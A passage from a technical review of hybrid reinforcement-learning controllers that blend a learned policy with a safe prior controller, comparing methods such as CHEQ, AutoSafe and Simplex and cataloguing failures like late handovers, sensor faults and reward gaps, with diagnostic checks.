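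In any blended controller, exploration noise shrinks with the learner's weight in the blend, but in AutoSafe this happens as the system nears the boundary. The actor's gradient also shrinks gradually and reaches zero only at the boundary.

The smooth weight does not provide the guarantee. Training adjusts p and the actor together to increase the estimated return, which does not directly favour caution. In the small system at x = 4.5, the margin measured against the full recoverable set is 0.19. With p = 25, the learner's weight is 99 per cent, and its worst proposal takes the state to 6.38. Even with p = 1, the worst learner takes the state just past 5 in two steps. AutoSafe therefore needs the same reserve for one bad action as Simplex does.

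The prior and its safe set also come from a linear model. Cao and colleagues find the largest ellipsoid in which linear feedback stabilises that model while keeping states and actions within their limits. Their derivation omits the unknown nonlinear part of the dynamics and states no bound on it, so the certificate strictly covers only the linear model, not the machine.

### The four-task comparison

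Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with seven other methods on four simulated tasks: balancing a cart-pole, regulating blood glucose, flying a quadrotor to a goal, and walking a four-legged robot over uneven ground. Each cell gives the return, then the number of violations during training, both averaged over five random seeds.

| Method | Cart-pole | Glucose | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
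| SAC alone | 479; 74 | −155; 24 | 0.6; 2,437 | 602; 1,896 |
| Simplex | 385; 0 | −124; 0 | 17.5; 50 | 1,881; 0.2 |
| Barrier-function filter | 448; 44 | −143; 13 | 132; 877 | 13; 17,502 |
| Adaptive blending (after Tian and colleagues) | 474; 40 | −384; 0 | 89; 47,150 | 477; 961 |
| Residual | 478; 16 | −503; 48 | 0.4; 1,259 | 1,494; 523 |
| Reward with a Lyapunov penalty | 475; 19 | −196; 20 | 0.1; 8,391 | 409; 2,082 |
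| Constrained learning with a Lagrangian penalty | 475; 99 | −193; 24 | 0.0; 262,756 | 18; 17,825 |
| AutoSafe | 478; 0 | −131; 0 | 741; 0 | 2,015; 0 |

The residual and adaptive-blending rows matter most for hybrid controllers. Both methods had a safe prior, but the residual method broke limits on all four tasks and adaptive blending on three. Averages can also hide how the failures were distributed across runs. For adaptive blending on the cart-pole, the mean of 39.8 and standard deviation of 89.0 are only possible if all 199 violations happened in one of the five runs, so the other four looked safe.

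AutoSafe's record of no violations depends partly on the threshold. Cao and colleagues describe zero as the default, but AutoSafe's quadrotor and four-legged robot results match the ones they list for a threshold of 0.5. With a threshold of zero, AutoSafe averaged one violation per run on each of these tasks. The higher threshold removed the violations but also lowered the four-legged robot's return from 3,485 to 2,015.

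The same threshold tests allow a fairer comparison with Simplex, by taking each method's best average return among settings with no violations:

| Task | Prior alone | Simplex | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 304 | 431 | 478 |
| Glucose | −130 to −142 | −124 | −131 |
| Quadrotor | 10 to 11 | 23 | 741 |
| Four-legged robot | 1,417 | 1,970 | 2,015 |

AutoSafe's advantage over Simplex was very large on the quadrotor and moderate on the cart-pole. On the four-legged robot, the difference was small compared with the variation between runs (standard deviation 427 for Simplex and 758 for AutoSafe). On the glucose task, AutoSafe did slightly worse than Simplex and about as well as the prior alone, so learning added little.

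The barrier-function results are weak evidence against barrier functions in general. Cao and colleagues defined h as the distance to each stated limit, which can be invalid, as we saw with the small system. When the limit is on position, force also can't immediately change how fast that distance shrinks, because it changes velocity first. Cao and colleagues report that the optimisation often had no solution near the boundary, and say that more tuning might help. The method was still slow in practice. On the four-legged robot, whose control loop runs every 5 milliseconds, it took 8.9 milliseconds to choose an action, compared with 2.8 for AutoSafe.

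These are the authors' own comparisons on five seeds, and they include neither CHEQ nor any other ensemble-based weight.

### When the prior and the learner have different goals

Cao and colleagues tested the effect of overrides on the cart-pole. The prior always steered the cart to position 0, while the learner was rewarded at 0, 0.1 or 0.2 metres. With a Simplex switch, overrides became less frequent at first. For the targets at 0.1 and 0.2 metres, they stopped declining after about 20,000 steps, while the critic's training error rose sharply and the task return suffered. AutoSafe kept learning at all three targets. Its learned p was higher when the learner's target was further from the prior's, which gave the learner more weight at the same margin.

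This supports the concern that frequent overrides disrupt learning. It doesn't contradict Oh and colleagues, because a Simplex switch is far from a perfect filter. Once the state is past the threshold, the switch overrides every proposal, including safe ones. Repeating the test with a filter that checks each action would show how much of the disruption comes from unnecessary overrides.

Cao and colleagues also trained AutoSafe on a physical cart-pole in three runs. A Raspberry Pi computed the actions 50 times a second, while a separate workstation trained the networks and sent updates. They report that interaction was safe, performance improved, and the prior's share fell over time. The experiment shows that the method is fast enough for small hardware. Three runs on one machine can't establish a low failure rate, and the comparison methods ran only in simulation.

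### Larger systems and learned models

The main obstacle to all these designs is finding a large enough safe set for a complicated machine. Yun and colleagues start with a small set around a resting point, where an engineer can certify a simple linear controller. They then train a backup policy to bring the system into that set quickly without breaking a limit. Before each action, the filter simulates the backup policy from the current state to work out which actions keep a safe return possible.

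The backup policy needs no certificate of its own, because the protected set contains only states from which the simulated return succeeds. If the policy is poor, the set is small but still safe. If the prior in the small system used only half the actuator's range, for example, its recoverable set would end at |x| = 2.5, and a learned backup that used the full range could double that set.

Yun and colleagues report complete safety and better performance than every baseline on lane keeping and on an aerobatic loop flown by a quadrotor with ten state variables. The safety guarantee assumes that the dynamics are known, deterministic and linear in the control input, and that the control rate is high enough. The method therefore still needs an accurate model, although it avoids computing the safe set directly.

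*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) learns the unknown part of the dynamics during training. After each step, it compares the predicted barrier value with the actual one. It uses the sizes of past errors to set a safety margin that should cover 98 per cent of them, and adds this margin to the barrier condition.

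In simulation with the margin, the system stayed in its safe set throughout training in all 100 runs on a cart-pole and 98 of 100 on a quadrotor. With the same barrier condition but no margin, it did so in 19 cart-pole runs and no quadrotor runs. Even small model errors can thus make a barrier function without a margin almost useless.

The result is better than the guarantee, which is only probabilistic. If the steps were independent, a 98 per cent chance of meeting the condition at each step would give only a 13 per cent chance of meeting it for 100 steps in a row. Errors in a dynamical system aren't independent, and missing the condition once doesn't necessarily take the system out of the safe set, but a designer who needs safety over a whole episode still needs a bound that covers all of it.

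A filter that works on a small system may also intervene far more often on a large one. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) report in *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* that the safety mechanism in their earlier work on a seven-jointed arm was active about 70 per cent of the time. That system added a bounded SAC correction to a classical controller and projected unsafe corrections onto a Lyapunov condition. A filter that is active that often determines much of what the arm does, so a good return is weak evidence of how well the learner performs.

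Cirrincione and Fagiolini attribute the figure to training the policy and the filter as adversaries. They prove that activation falls to zero at the optimum if training includes the safety condition as a constraint, but training may stop well short of the optimum. Their new experiments also use a two-jointed arm, so the explanation remains untested on the arm where the problem appeared.

### Using an ensemble weight with a filter

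An ensemble weight and a filter address different problems, and a hybrid controller can use both. The ensemble weight reduces the learner's influence where the critics lack data. The filter prevents a violation when that reduction is too small or too late. There appears to be no published test of the combination, but the designs above suggest how to arrange one step:

1. The learner proposes an action for the current weight, and the controller blends it with the prior's.
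2. The filter checks the blended action. If it passes, the machine executes it, and otherwise the machine executes the prior's action or the closest permitted one.
3. The program stores the proposal, the weight, the result and whether the filter intervened.
4. The controller computes the next weight from the critics' disagreement and from the safety margin, and uses the lower of the two.

The filter must check the blended action because blending two safe actions, such as steering left and steering right around an obstacle, can produce an unsafe one. The guarantee then depends only on the filter's own assumptions, not on CHEQ's minimum weight of 0.2 or its one-step delay.

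Step 4 uses the margin because overrides can make the critics agree even when the learner's proposals are unsafe. If the filter replaces every unsafe proposal near the boundary with the prior's action, all of these proposals have the same outcome. The critics learn that outcome, their disagreement falls, and CHEQ's rule raises the learner's weight in the states where the filter intervenes most. If disagreement gives a weight of 0.9 there and AutoSafe's rule gives 0.3, the controller should use 0.3.

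In step 3, the program should store the weight it used for blending, even when the filter intervened. The filter is then a fixed part of the environment, so a given state, proposal and weight have the same effect throughout training. If the program recorded a weight of zero for every override, the critics would have no data on unsafe proposals at high weights and might overestimate their value.

A small penalty for each override would help the critics learn lower values for unsafe proposals than for safe ones. With a perfect filter and λ = 1, the penalty doesn't lower the best achievable return, because the best safe policy never triggers the filter. If the filter is more cautious and overrides some safe actions, the penalty discourages those too, so it should stay small.

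A predictive filter would be the natural choice for CHEQ's racing car, which failed on unfamiliar tracks after handovers that came too late. To test whether the prior can still recover, the filter could simulate the blended action followed by the prior's driving until the car is slow and close to the centre line, and reject the action if the simulated car leaves the track. On a real car, the filter's reliability would depend on how well the model predicts tyre grip, since overestimating grip would let the learner enter a bend too fast for the prior to correct.

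## How hybrid controllers fail and how each failure shows

A safety filter is only as reliable as its model and its sensors, and many hybrid controllers run without one. A builder therefore needs to recognise failures from recorded data. At every control step, a useful log stores the sensor readings, the prior's action, the learner's proposal, the executed action, the weight λ, each critic's value and any override. Several of the failures below leave the disagreement u unchanged, so u alone would not reveal them.

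### Handover that comes too late

In CHEQ's few failed runs on unfamiliar tracks, the handover to the prior came too late to save the car. The small system, next x = 1.2x + u, shows how little time there can be for a handover. The numbers are a calculation for this one system, not a published result.

Suppose the learner has full weight and keeps choosing the action +1, which pushes the state outward. Starting at x = 1, the state moves to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37. CHEQ's weight drops one step late, so the learner always takes one more action at full weight after the alarm.

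| Alarm at x = | Handover at x = | Prior in full control | Learner keeps 20 per cent and still pushes outward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | Recovers | Recovers |
| 2.2 | 3.64 | Recovers | Runs away |
| 3.64 | 5.37 | Runs away | Runs away |

If the alarm sounds at x = 2.2, the prior takes over at x = 3.64 and needs six steps to reach the region where x halves at every step. An alarm one step later is too late, because the prior would take over at x = 5.37, which is outside the recoverable set.

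If the learner keeps 20 per cent of the action, the strongest inward push drops from 1 to 0.6 and the recoverable limit falls from 5 to 3. The alarm at 2.2 then fails too. From 3.64, which is above the new limit, the state rises to 3.77, then 3.92, and passes 5 on the seventh step.

In the log, a late handover looks like a failure of the prior, because the system exceeds the limit while the prior is supplying most of the action. The state at handover is more informative than the state at the crash. A tester can provoke the failure by forcing handovers at random moments while the trained learner is supplying most of the action, and record the states from which the system recovers. The learner should keep its minimum weight during this test, as it would in operation.

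Handing control to the prior earlier reduces violations but lowers the return by an amount that depends on the machine. Cao and colleagues varied the safety margin at which AutoSafe gives the prior full control, from 0 (the edge of the safe set) to 1 (the prior always acts). Each cell gives the return, then the number of violations, averaged over five runs.

| Margin at handover | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
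|---|---|---|
| 0 | 498; 1.0 | 3,485; 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 564; 0.2 | 2,550; 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 741; 0 | 2,015; 0 |
| 0.75 | 694; 0 | 1,479; 0 |
| 1 | 10; 0 | 1,417; 0 |

Moving the handover from 0 to 0.5 improved safety and return on the quadrotor, but reduced the four-legged robot's return by 42 per cent. Violations were rare, which is hard to see from the averages. An average of 0.2 means one violation in five runs, so the difference between handovers of 0.25 and 0.5 on the quadrotor could easily be chance.

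### The share that the learner keeps

After training, the learner no longer needs a minimum weight to collect data on its own actions. But lowering the minimum to zero could make the critics agree and restore the learner's weight, as described earlier.

A separate rule for returning control would avoid this. In the small system, the prior could keep full control until |x| is below 1.43, regardless of how much the critics disagree. But the learner would contribute nothing during those steps, and in training it would learn nothing about its own actions there.

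A legged robot in *PROOF* (2026) has a similar leak. The robot has a depth camera but should walk as if it had none when the image is unreliable. Training the network to reduce its visual features to zero in such cases is not enough, because small remaining values can still affect the movement. The design therefore adds a gate that responds to the network's estimate of its own uncertainty.

Such a leak can be found by comparing the executed action with the prior's action in the log. If the difference keeps pointing toward the limit after a handover, the learner's remaining share is hindering the recovery. Replaying the episode in a simulator with λ = 0 shows whether that share caused the failure or the handover came too late anyway.

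### Critics that agree after the machine has changed

In a more serious failure, the weight stays high after the machine changes. CHEQ's critics receive the state, the proposal and the weight. Their outputs don't depend on whether the machine then responds as expected, so the change does not affect u until it produces unfamiliar inputs.

Suppose the reward in the small system is highest at x = 3, and the learner has learned to hold the state there with an action of −0.6. The critics have more data on this state than on any other, and their estimates agree. Then a heavier load raises the growth factor from 1.2 to 1.4. The same action now takes x from 3 to 3.6, but the critics' disagreement at x = 3 is unchanged.

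An instant handover would not have helped either, because the state was already outside the recoverable set when the load changed. With the new factor, that set ends at 2.5, since 1.4 × 2.5 − 1 = 2.5.

The racing car could fail in the same way on a wet track. Cramer and colleagues give the learner the car's velocity, yaw rate and steering angle and the shape of the track ahead, but no measure of grip. The critics would receive the same inputs on the approach to a bend whether the track was wet or dry, and could begin to disagree only once the car had started to slide.

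### Sensor faults affect the prior too

A handover offers little protection against a faulty sensor when both controllers use the same readings. Suppose the prior has full control of the small system and the sensor freezes at 0.5 while the true state is also 0.5. The prior then outputs −0.35 at every step. The true state moves to 0.25 and then to −0.05, where the prior's output should become positive, but the frozen reading keeps it at −0.35. The true state passes −5 on the tenth step, while the critics still receive the familiar reading of 0.5.

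Delay is harder to notice because every reading is a real measurement. If the prior acts on readings that are one step old, the small system still settles, with some oscillation. If the readings are two steps old, small oscillations grow by about 6 per cent a step.

Comparing each reading with a prediction reveals the frozen sensor immediately. After an action of −0.35 at x = 0.5, the next reading should be 0.25, but it is still 0.5. The same comparison reveals the heavier load, where the model predicts 3 and the sensor measures 3.6. The prediction has to use the executed action rather than the learner's proposal, or every handover will look like a fault.

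### Evidence on faults and changed dynamics

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested fifteen fault detectors in six simulated environments, with ten trained policies in each. The main comparison covers noisy readings, readings that randomly drop to zero, a sudden shift in the readings and a stuck actuator. AUROC is roughly the chance that a detector scores a step after the fault higher than a comparable step without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

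| Detector | Compares its prediction with the measured next state? | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among several models | No | 0.864 |
| Prediction error of one model | Yes | 0.911 |
| PEDM, prediction error of an ensemble | Yes | 0.917 |
| ACTI, the new method | Yes | 0.958 |

The models here predict the next state, not the return, so 0.864 does not measure CHEQ's critics. It does suggest that disagreement detects many faults but misses some that a simple prediction check would catch. The fairest comparison is with the single model's 0.911, because ACTI's higher score comes partly from averaging over 20 steps, which added 0.040 in a separate test at medium severity.

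ACTI combines a model that predicts forward with one that predicts backward. A simpler, forward-only version did about as well and raised alarms sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend it.

Even a good detector raises false alarms. At the setting where ACTI catches 95 per cent of the steps after a fault, it also flags 12.8 per cent of normal steps. On a robot that acts 20 times a second, that would average two or three false alarms a second, probably in clusters. A designer might accept this rate if a flag only triggers a cautious limit on λ, but not if it triggers an emergency stop.

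These averages leave out changed dynamics, because tests that rescale the system's movements had usable severity levels in only three of the six environments. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), the benchmark behind this work, found that PEDM was the best of eight detectors for changed dynamics in a simulated lunar lander, though with a trade-off in detection speed. The work also warns that results for delayed observations need careful interpretation.

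Earlier results are more favourable to ensembles. In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) altered the physical parameters of simulated systems and found that ensembles detected the change best of three uncertainty methods. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) is closer to CHEQ because it studies agents that learn values. Its ensembles recognised unfamiliar situations reliably, and larger changes more accurately, while a dropout method failed.

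The results are compatible, since changed physics eventually leads to unfamiliar states, which an ensemble can detect. For a hybrid controller, though, that detection may come too late. *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) notes that the first states after a change in physics may look very similar to normal ones.

A detector that needs little computation can run beside the controller. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) report in *DEEDEE* that a detector using only an average over the episode and a measure of similarity to the training data needs about 600 times less computation than strong earlier methods and is about 5 percentage points more accurate. An average over an episode seems better suited to deciding whether to stop and retrain than to triggering a handover within a few steps.

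The temporal-difference error of CHEQ's critics can also serve as a check, with almost no extra computation. It uses the measured reward and next state, so it can be large while u stays low. Suppose every critic estimates a value of 10 for the current state and 7 for the next, and the reward is 0.1. The error is then 0.1 + 0.99 × 7 − 10 = −2.97, even though u is zero. This error is noisy and has the other weaknesses described earlier, so it is safer as an additional reason to lower λ than as a replacement for u.

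### Testing the alarm

To test for confident errors, a builder can change friction, load or actuator strength partway through a simulated run, then freeze, shift and delay the sensor readings one at a time. Each altered run needs a matching run with the same random seed and no fault for comparison. Detector scores often drift during a normal episode, so the fault may not be the cause of a rise that follows it. In an earlier evaluation that Mittag and colleagues describe, one detector's AUROC was 0.90 when they ignored this drift and 0.54 when they compared matching time steps.

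The threshold can also come from these tests. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) does this for a learner that operates an electricity network, with a conventional optimiser as the fallback. It identifies critical states, which are held-out states where the learner does much worse than a reference policy, then sets the threshold so that the learner's uncertainty falls below it in only a chosen share of them. With 200 critical states and an allowed miss rate of 5 per cent, ten would fall below the threshold.

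Setting the threshold this way is better than basing it on the usual range of u, because it connects the threshold with actual poor performance. The drawback is unnecessary handovers. If many critical states have low u, the threshold must be so low that the fallback acts most of the time, which would suggest that u is the wrong signal. The miss rate applies only to conditions like those in the held-out set.

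### Deliberate interference

Small, deliberately chosen changes to a neural network's input can greatly change its output, as researchers have shown for image classifiers and reinforcement-learning policies. Uncertainty estimates are also vulnerable because networks compute them from the same inputs, so low uncertainty is no evidence that an input is genuine.

The experiments on CHEQ and AutoSafe did not include an attacker, and Mittag and colleagues injected faults that did not adapt to the detector. These experiments therefore don't measure how well a hybrid controller withstands an attack, but the controller's weight rule suggests two weaknesses.

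A manipulated observation could lower the critics' disagreement, u, and keep the learner in control when the prior should take over. In CHEQ's racing settings, lowering u from 0.15 to 0.03 raises the learner's weight from 0.2 to 1. That drop of 0.12 is small compared with the critics' value estimates, which are typically around 10.

Interference could also raise disagreement and force a handover to the prior. At best this slows the machine, but the handover can itself cause a failure, for example if a car is entering a bend too fast for the prior to handle. During training, false readings also enter the replay buffer, where the learner may use them for up to a million steps.

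A change in the weight is worth investigating when an independent sensor shows nothing unusual, though ordinary noise can also cause one. The prediction check will catch crude manipulation, such as a frozen or jumping signal, but it may miss an attacker who can supply a sequence of false readings that are physically consistent.

A builder can measure how sensitive the weight λ is to sensor error by searching in a simulator for the reading errors, within the sensor's stated tolerance, that change λ most. If errors that small can move λ across its whole range, normal sensor noise may occasionally do so too. The strongest remedy is to give the prior and the safety filter a separate sensor, but this adds cost, calibration work, and false alarms when the two sensors differ for harmless reasons.

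### A weight that oscillates

On Cramer and colleagues' polishing robot, the fluctuating weight made the tool chatter, which added noise to the force measurements. That noise can change how much the critics disagree, so the problem may partly sustain itself.

The log shows the weight λ repeatedly rising and falling, with vibration at the same frequency. A tester can check whether these changes cause the vibration by holding λ at its recent average for a few seconds. If the vibration stops, they were the cause; otherwise, the prior or the learner is a more likely cause.

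Averaging u over ten steps smoothed the weight on the robot, but it also delays the handover to the prior when u rises suddenly. Suppose the controller in the small system uses CHEQ's racing limits, and u has stayed at 0.01 until it jumps to 0.3 at x = 1. Without averaging, the weight falls to 0.2 by the time x reaches 2.2, and the system recovers. With averaging, the next weights are 0.94, 0.75 and 0.55, and a learner that keeps pushing outward takes the state to 3.52, 4.72 and 5.77.

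An asymmetric rule, which lets the weight fall immediately but rise by at most 0.05 per step, would avoid most of this delay. In the earlier example where λ alternated between 0.2 and 1.0, this rule would bring it to 0.6 in eight steps and hold it there, if disagreement rises evenly with the weight. The learner would need at least 16 steps to go from the minimum weight to full control, or 0.8 seconds at the robot's 20 steps per second. A single noisy value of u could also take control away from the learner, so the rule would make late handovers less common but unnecessary ones more common.

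### Lasting dependence on the prior

The learner needs data collected at high weights before the critics' estimates can agree there, but the rule allows high weights only when those estimates agree. Training can therefore stall with the weight λ close to its minimum. Frequent overrides can have a similar effect, as in the cart-pole test, where the learner's need for the Simplex switch stopped falling.

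Cao and colleagues tested adaptive blending that gave the prior almost full control at the start. Early training was safe, and on the cart-pole and glucose tasks the learner could learn from data that came mostly from the prior's actions. But on the harder tasks, a learned weight allowed too little effective exploration, and performance barely improved. A fixed schedule that shifted control to the learner caused frequent violations and produced data that weren't informative enough for the learner to learn well.

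Dependence on the prior is not always a fault, since the polishing robot worked well with a low weight. It becomes a problem if the prior limits performance or if the plan is to remove the prior eventually.

A low λ late in training does not distinguish these cases. A builder can run the trained controller at several fixed weights, in a simulator or under a filter, and compare both return and disagreement:

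- If return rises with the weight, the limits on u are probably too strict.
- If return falls and disagreement rises, the learner lacks data at high weights.
- If return stays flat, the learner may have little to add, and a fixed low weight would be simpler.

Where data are lacking, the controller can use a slightly higher weight for part of each training episode, in states well inside the recoverable set. This temporarily lowers performance, as it did on the polishing robot, and may also cause more failures.

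### A prior that is wrong or out of date

Every handover assumes that the prior still works. For example, if wear or a new load stops the prior from reaching the goal, the goal-reaching guarantee of Malaniya and colleagues no longer holds, even though the software has not changed.

Normal operation may show little sign of a failure. In the small system, the heavier load halves the recoverable set, but the only sign is that small deviations settle more slowly. The prior still brings them back to zero, but they shrink by 30 per cent a step instead of 50, so reducing a deviation to a hundredth takes 13 steps instead of 7.

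A weakened actuator can go undetected. If its maximum push falls from 1 to 0.6, the prior behaves as before while |x| is below 0.86, but the recoverable limit drops from 5 to 3. Only a test that demands the full push will reveal the loss. It therefore makes sense to run the prior alone at regular intervals, including from difficult but protected starting states, and to compare its recovery times with those from commissioning.

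Retuning the prior violates CHEQ's assumption that the prior never changes. At x = 1 and λ = 0.2, a proposal of +1 leads to a next state of 0.84 with the original gain of 0.7. If an engineer raises the gain to 0.9, the same proposal leads to 0.68. The replay buffer then contains both outcomes for identical inputs. Clearing the buffer solves this but discards data that was hard to collect. Transitions recorded near λ = 1 are worth keeping, since the prior had almost no effect on them.

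The safe limits can change while the machine stays the same. Cao and colleagues adapted AutoSafe's recoverable region during operation so that a simulated cart-pole could reach its target between two moving obstacles and a quadrotor could fly around an obstacle. Their evidence is a set of example runs. They acknowledge that an inaccurate model can limit performance and that disturbances may require the prior itself to adapt.

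### A reward that omits the danger

The critics estimate future reward, so their estimates for an action can agree even when the action is dangerous in a way the reward doesn't measure. In the log, return and λ are high and u is low, while some physical quantity gets worse.

CHEQ's polishing reward has terms for position along and across the path, speed, direction of movement and contact force, but none for the tool's tilt. Cramer and colleagues' calculation of how much material the tool removes also assumes that the tool stays aligned with the surface. The learner could therefore tilt the tool without directly losing reward, until it broke an orientation limit. Nothing suggests that the trained robot did this, but a good return can't rule it out.

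The force term has a similar gap. It uses only the magnitude of the measured force, so 5 N sideways earns the same reward as 5 N into the surface.

A reward that penalizes crashes can still favor dangerous driving if the penalty is too small. A racing car that drives at a steady 10 m/s and never crashes has a discounted return of 10. A car at 12 m/s has the same expected return if it crashes about once every 1,000 steps, even with a crash penalty of 10 and no reward after the crash. This calculation uses CHEQ's reward for speed, assumes the size of the penalty, and leaves out SAC's bonus for randomness. A learner that crashes slightly less often than this at 12 m/s would get a higher expected return by driving at the higher speed.

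Safety limits can also fail to cover dangerous states. In the glucose task of Cao and colleagues, a violation means a level below 10 or above 1,000, while the normal fasting level in the simulation is 138. If the unit is milligrams per decilitre, falling glucose would become a medical emergency well before it reached 10. Adaptive blending had no violations on this task, but its return was much worse than that of the prior alone. Because the return is based on a clinical risk score, it reflected a problem that the violation count missed.

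To look for such gaps, a builder can list the ways the machine could cause harm and record a physical measurement for each, whether or not it appears in the reward. The episodes with the highest returns deserve the closest inspection, because that is where a learner is most likely to have exploited an omission. A hard limit in the safety filter is usually better than another penalty, if the filter can measure the danger. A new penalty changes the scale of the Q-values, so the limits on u need recalibrating.

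### From symptom to likely cause

Some failures leave similar traces, so each row includes a check that helps to separate the likely cause from the alternatives.

| Symptom in the log | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| λ falls, then a limit breaks while the prior supplies most of the action | Late handover | Replay from the handover state with λ = 0; the prior still fails |
| The same, but the prior recovers in the replay | Learner's minimum weight | See whether the learner's share pushed toward the limit |
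| λ is high and u is low, but measured states differ from predictions | Changed machine or faulty sensor | Compare with an independent sensor; if the two agree, suspect the machine |
| A reading stays constant or lags while the actions vary | Frozen or delayed sensor | Apply a small known action and time the response |
| λ changes sharply while an independent sensor shows nothing unusual | Sensor noise or deliberate interference | Repeat with the independent sensor as the input |
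| λ reverses every few steps and the machine vibrates | Oscillating weight | Hold λ constant and see whether the vibration stops |
| λ stays near its minimum late in training | Limits on u too strict, too little data at high weights, or little for the learner to add | Compare return and disagreement at several fixed weights |
| Recovery under the prior alone takes longer than at commissioning | Prior out of date or actuator worn | Test the actuator at full strength and re-estimate the model |
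| λ rises in states where the filter often intervenes | Overrides are making the critics agree | Compare λ with the safety margin in those states |
| Return is high and u is low, but wear, force or another physical measurement gets worse | Reward or limits omit the danger | Inspect the highest-return episodes for that measurement |
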